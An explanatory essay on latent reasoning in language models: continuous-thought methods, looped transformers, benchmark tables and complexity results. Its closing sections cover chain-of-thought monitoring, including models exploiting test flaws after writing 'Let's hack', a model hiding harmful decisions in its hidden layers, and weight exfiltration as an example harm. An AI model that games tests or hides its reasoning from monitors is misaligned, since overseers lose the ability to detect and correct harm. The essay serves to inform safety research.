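The online essay *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* points out that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, roughly the size of one number in a hidden vector. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. Each of its hidden vectors has 5,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 84,480 bits, 5,280 times as many as a token carries.

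The model loses some of this information when it turns the vector into probabilities and more when the program picks a token, as *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains. Suppose three possible next steps have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Once the program has picked one, the first layer receives no information about the other two.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, add that most words in a chain only make it read well and a few require difficult planning, but the model spends about the same amount of computing on each. They also cite brain scans in which the regions that process language stay mostly inactive while people reason. Vectors have an advantage in training too, because a small change to the weights changes a vector slightly, which makes it possible to calculate how each earlier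 vector affected the final error. The same change usually doesn't alter which token is chosen, so there is no effect to measure.

However, the next step may need much less information than a vector can hold. The five cups have 120 possible orders, which take less than 7 bits, so one token is enough. If a step needs more, the model can write several tokens, which slows the model down, but the limit on what each token can hold doesn't by itself make a task impossible. Picking a token also rounds the result to a definite value, which stops small numerical errors from building up over a long calculation.

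### Returning the last hidden vector

Hao and colleagues built a model called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model converts each token *x*_t into an input vector *e*(*x*_t). After reading the question and a marker at position *i*, Coconut stops choosing tokens and uses the final layer's vector from each position as the input at the next:

*e*(*x*_1), …, *e*(*x*_i), *h*_i, *h*_(i+1), …

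After a fixed number of these vectors, a second marker switches the model back to words. Each vector enters at the first layer, so it adds a full pass through the layers to the model's sequential computation, like a written token but unlike a filler dot.

Coconut trains a model in stages, starting with complete written chains of reasoning. Stage *k* replaces the first *k* written steps with vectors and scores the model only on the remaining text. The vectors therefore have to help the model predict that text, but they don't have to encode the deleted words.

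The researchers started from GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In one of their tests, ProsQA, the model must find a path through a web of statements that link made-up categories, such as "lempus" and "rorpus". To see how much probability the model gave each path, they made it switch to words early. In one case, after the first vector, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After the second vector it gave 87% to "rorpus", which can only be reached through a different first step. The first vector had kept several options open, which Hao and colleagues compare to a search that explores many routes at once.

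| Method | GSM8K (word problems) | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (logic with more dead ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat the written chain of thought by almost 20 points, but pause tokens did practically as well as Coconut, so the gain seems to come from the staged training rather than from feeding back vectors. The word problems are better evidence for the vectors, because Coconut beat pause tokens by 10 points on them. Coconut still scored 9 points below the written chain, but it used about 8 tokens instead of about 25.

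A later method, CODI, trains a model to give the right answer and, at certain steps, to match the hidden vectors of a model that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes versions of both methods with up to four billion weights.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones. Running *k* layers *L* times takes as much computing as running *kL* different layers once, but the model stores the weights of only *k*. When asked to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps, a single layer run once got 0% right, a single layer run 12 times got 99.6%, and 12 different layers got 100%.

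They also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text:

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Facts from memory | Mathematical word problems | Simple reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

The exercises in the last column include following assignments such as *a* = 1, *c* = *a*. Looping helped with these and with word problems much more than with remembering facts, which fits the proof by Yu and colleagues that storing arbitrary answers takes weights. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the total depth, so returns diminish and each doubling of the loops adds about the same number of points.

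A model with a fixed number of loops is equivalent to a deeper network of fixed depth, so at log precision it fits inside TC0. For the model to solve serial tasks of any length, the number of loops has to grow with the input. Saunshi and colleagues proved that one layer run about log₂ *n* times can combine *n* rearrangements of the cups. They also proved that *m* loops can imitate a chain of *m* tokens. The model gets *m* blank positions after the question, and each loop fills in the next one. This second proof covers only chains without random choices.

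Geiping and colleagues tried looping on a larger scale, with 3.5 billion weights and 800 billion tokens of training text. Two layers turn the text into vectors *e*, a block *R* of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers score the next token. The repeated part starts from random numbers *s*_0 and computes

*s*_i = *R*(*e*, *s*_(i−1))

so every loop gets the question again along with the latest result. With 32 loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

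On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 0% with one loop and 42% with 32. It wrote out its steps in this test, so the loops added to its written reasoning rather than replacing it. After 180 billion tokens of training, a version trained to run the block only once scored 2% and the looped version scored 10%, but the looped version also did far more computing per token. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, scored 66% on the same test after training on five times as much text.

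Looping also lets a model use more computation on harder tokens. Software can stop the loop when another round barely changes the probabilities. With this rule, the model used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on questions about high-school mathematics. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that loops also don't lengthen the sequence, whereas each of Coconut's vectors takes up a position in it.

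Ouro is a more recent family of looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the base Ouro models were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the larger Ouro model scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME (8 of 30 problems) after training with rewards for its hidden steps. An ordinary Qwen3 model with four billion weights scored 3.3% (1 problem) after GRPO training. The models also differed in their training data and rewards, so we can't tell how much the loops contributed.

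### Parallel steps and random samples

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) examines when each approach needs fewer steps. It represents a calculation as a diagram in which arrows lead to each operation from the results it uses. A written chain can work through the diagram one operation per token. A latent model can do all the operations at the same level at once, so its number of steps depends only on the longest path through the diagram. For example, merging 64 rearrangements of the cups in pairs takes 63 operations, but a latent model can do them in six rounds.

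Small trained models mostly followed this pattern:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding whether a route exists | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
| Measuring how much two strings differ | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

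The looped models needed fewer steps, but chains of 64 written steps were slightly more accurate on two of the four tasks. Each loop also does more computation than a written step, since it recalculates every position while a written token adds only one. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar because generating one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

Xu and Sato's theorem uses the classes TC^*k*, which are like TC0 but allow circuits whose depth grows as (log *n*)^*k*. With log precision, (log *n*)^*k* latent steps can compute exactly what TC^*k* circuits can, while the same number of written tokens can compute nothing beyond TC^(*k*−1). They prove the limit on written tokens by dividing the chain into blocks of log *n* tokens, each of which a constant-depth circuit can simulate. If the two classes differ, latent reasoning solves more problems in the same number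 of steps. But the theorem allows the latent vectors to grow wide enough to hold many results at once. A longer chain can also make up the difference, since chains of polynomial length can solve every problem in P.

Written chains have the advantage when a task benefits from randomness. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches, and the model must estimate how many of the 1,048,576 settings turn it on. With a written chain, it can generate 1,000 random settings by drawing tokens at random, then check each one. If 250 of them turn the lamp on, it can estimate that a quarter of all settings do, or 262,144. In Xu and Sato's definition, a latent model makes no random choices until it writes part of its output, so it can't take samples along the way.

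One theorem shows that chains of thought can approximate some counts that latent models, which feed back hidden states, can't. It assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomised method but no efficient deterministic one. This assumption is doubtful, because many complexity theorists suspect that efficient algorithms never really need randomness. A latent model could also draw random vectors, as in NF-CoT, a method described in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026). The theorem therefore shows an advantage of random sampling, which doesn't have to involve words.

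### Trading written tokens for loops

A model can also combine the two approaches by running several loops for each token it writes. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) designed a family of transformers that simulate a Turing machine this way. Each transformer represents the machine's tape with queues, reading from the front and adding to the back. It runs the same layers *L* times per token, and each loop performs one step of the queues.

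With *L* = 1, the model writes the state after every step, like an ordinary chain of thought. With *L* = 3, it might write the states at steps 6, 9 and 12, while steps 7, 8, 10 and 11 happen only in its hidden layers. In the cup puzzle, this would be like writing the order after every third move. The number of tokens and the context window shrink by a factor of *L*, but the number of sequential steps and the total stored data don't.

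The design can't eliminate the text. Cycling through the queues takes many steps for each step of the original Turing machine, and the loops can carry out only about that many between written tokens. Even with the largest *L* allowed, the bound is about one token per step of the original machine. Zhou and Lu also assume that the right keys and values are in memory at the start, and they didn't train any models. They suspect that a large *L* would be hard to learn, because next-token training scores only the states that the model writes.

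### Costs of training and use

Training on written chains takes less computation because the network can process all the positions in a supplied text at once. Coconut can't compute its second vector until the first has gone through every layer, so training with *n* vectors takes *n* + 1 passes, one after another. Coconut also still depends on written reasoning, since it did no better than answering immediately when trained without the stages that start from written chains.

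Learning from rewards is also harder, because the policy gradient needs a probability for each choice, and Coconut doesn't assign probabilities to its vectors. NF-CoT solves this by sampling vectors from a distribution whose probabilities it can calculate.

Training can fail in ways specific to looped models. In the first large run by Geiping and colleagues, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one. A third run succeeded after changes to the layers and a much lower learning rate. To save memory, the researchers calculated its training updates through only the last eight loops. Looped models also take more computing to use after training, since four loops need roughly four times as much per token as one.

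### Readable steps and oversight

Latent reasoning also hides intermediate steps from people. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this matters for safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, probably require long planning.
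2. A transformer can carry out a long enough series of dependent steps only if it passes some of the results through its chain.
3. People can usually read the chain, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do.
4. A monitor, which is an automated system that reads chains, can therefore spot signs of planned harm and block the action or ask for a review.

Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how often models write such things because they need to and how often they do it out of habit. The difference matters because training could remove a habit, but a model that needs to write out its steps can't do the task without them.

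Even if the argument is right, a monitor could still miss the harmful part. A chain can be necessary without being a faithful record of the model's reasoning, so a model might write down harmless calculations and make a short harmful decision in its hidden layers. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks. As models get better at reasoning within a single pass, fewer tasks will require a chain.

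The third step could also stop being true. Extensive training that rewards correct answers without requiring readable English may lead a model to write chains that people can't follow. Training a model to produce chains that look safe may teach it to leave out the real reasons. A model that has information about the monitor might deliberately disguise its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking such changes by having another language model rate how readable a chain is and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains.

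Latent reasoning undermines the second step of the argument for oversight, to a degree that depends on how much computing the model can do between readable words. In a 61-layer model that writes tokens, a result can pass through at most 61 layers before it has to become text. If the model ran all its layers four times per token, the limit would be 244 layers, as in an ordinary but deeper network. If it could feed back 1,000 hidden vectors before writing anything, the limit would be 61,061 layers. A few loops therefore weaken the argument only a little, but long chains of hidden vectors could remove the need to write anything a monitor could read.

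Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the length of the longest calculation without a readable intermediate step "opaque serial depth". Their figure of 11,662 operations for the largest Gemma 3 model is an upper limit on this depth. The measure depends on what counts as readable, since a model could also pass on tokens that mean nothing to people. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues propose a standard for this. Under their version of the measure, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly over recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers.

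Hidden vectors are partly readable. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first vector for a word problem back into tokens, they found numbers needed for the calculation. But this was a small model that had learned from written chains, and the vectors of larger models trained in other ways may be harder to read. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrids that do some reasoning in vectors and keep some visible.

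They also recommend that developers weigh the loss of readable chains of thought before adopting a new architecture, and explain the decision publicly if they release the model. They don't ask developers to promise to preserve chains of thought in their current form, because training the reasoning directly might make models safer. Sheffield and colleagues also want developers to report opaque serial depth. Developers can work it out from the architecture and the plans for training and use, so they can spot a potential problem before training starts instead of having to test a finished model.
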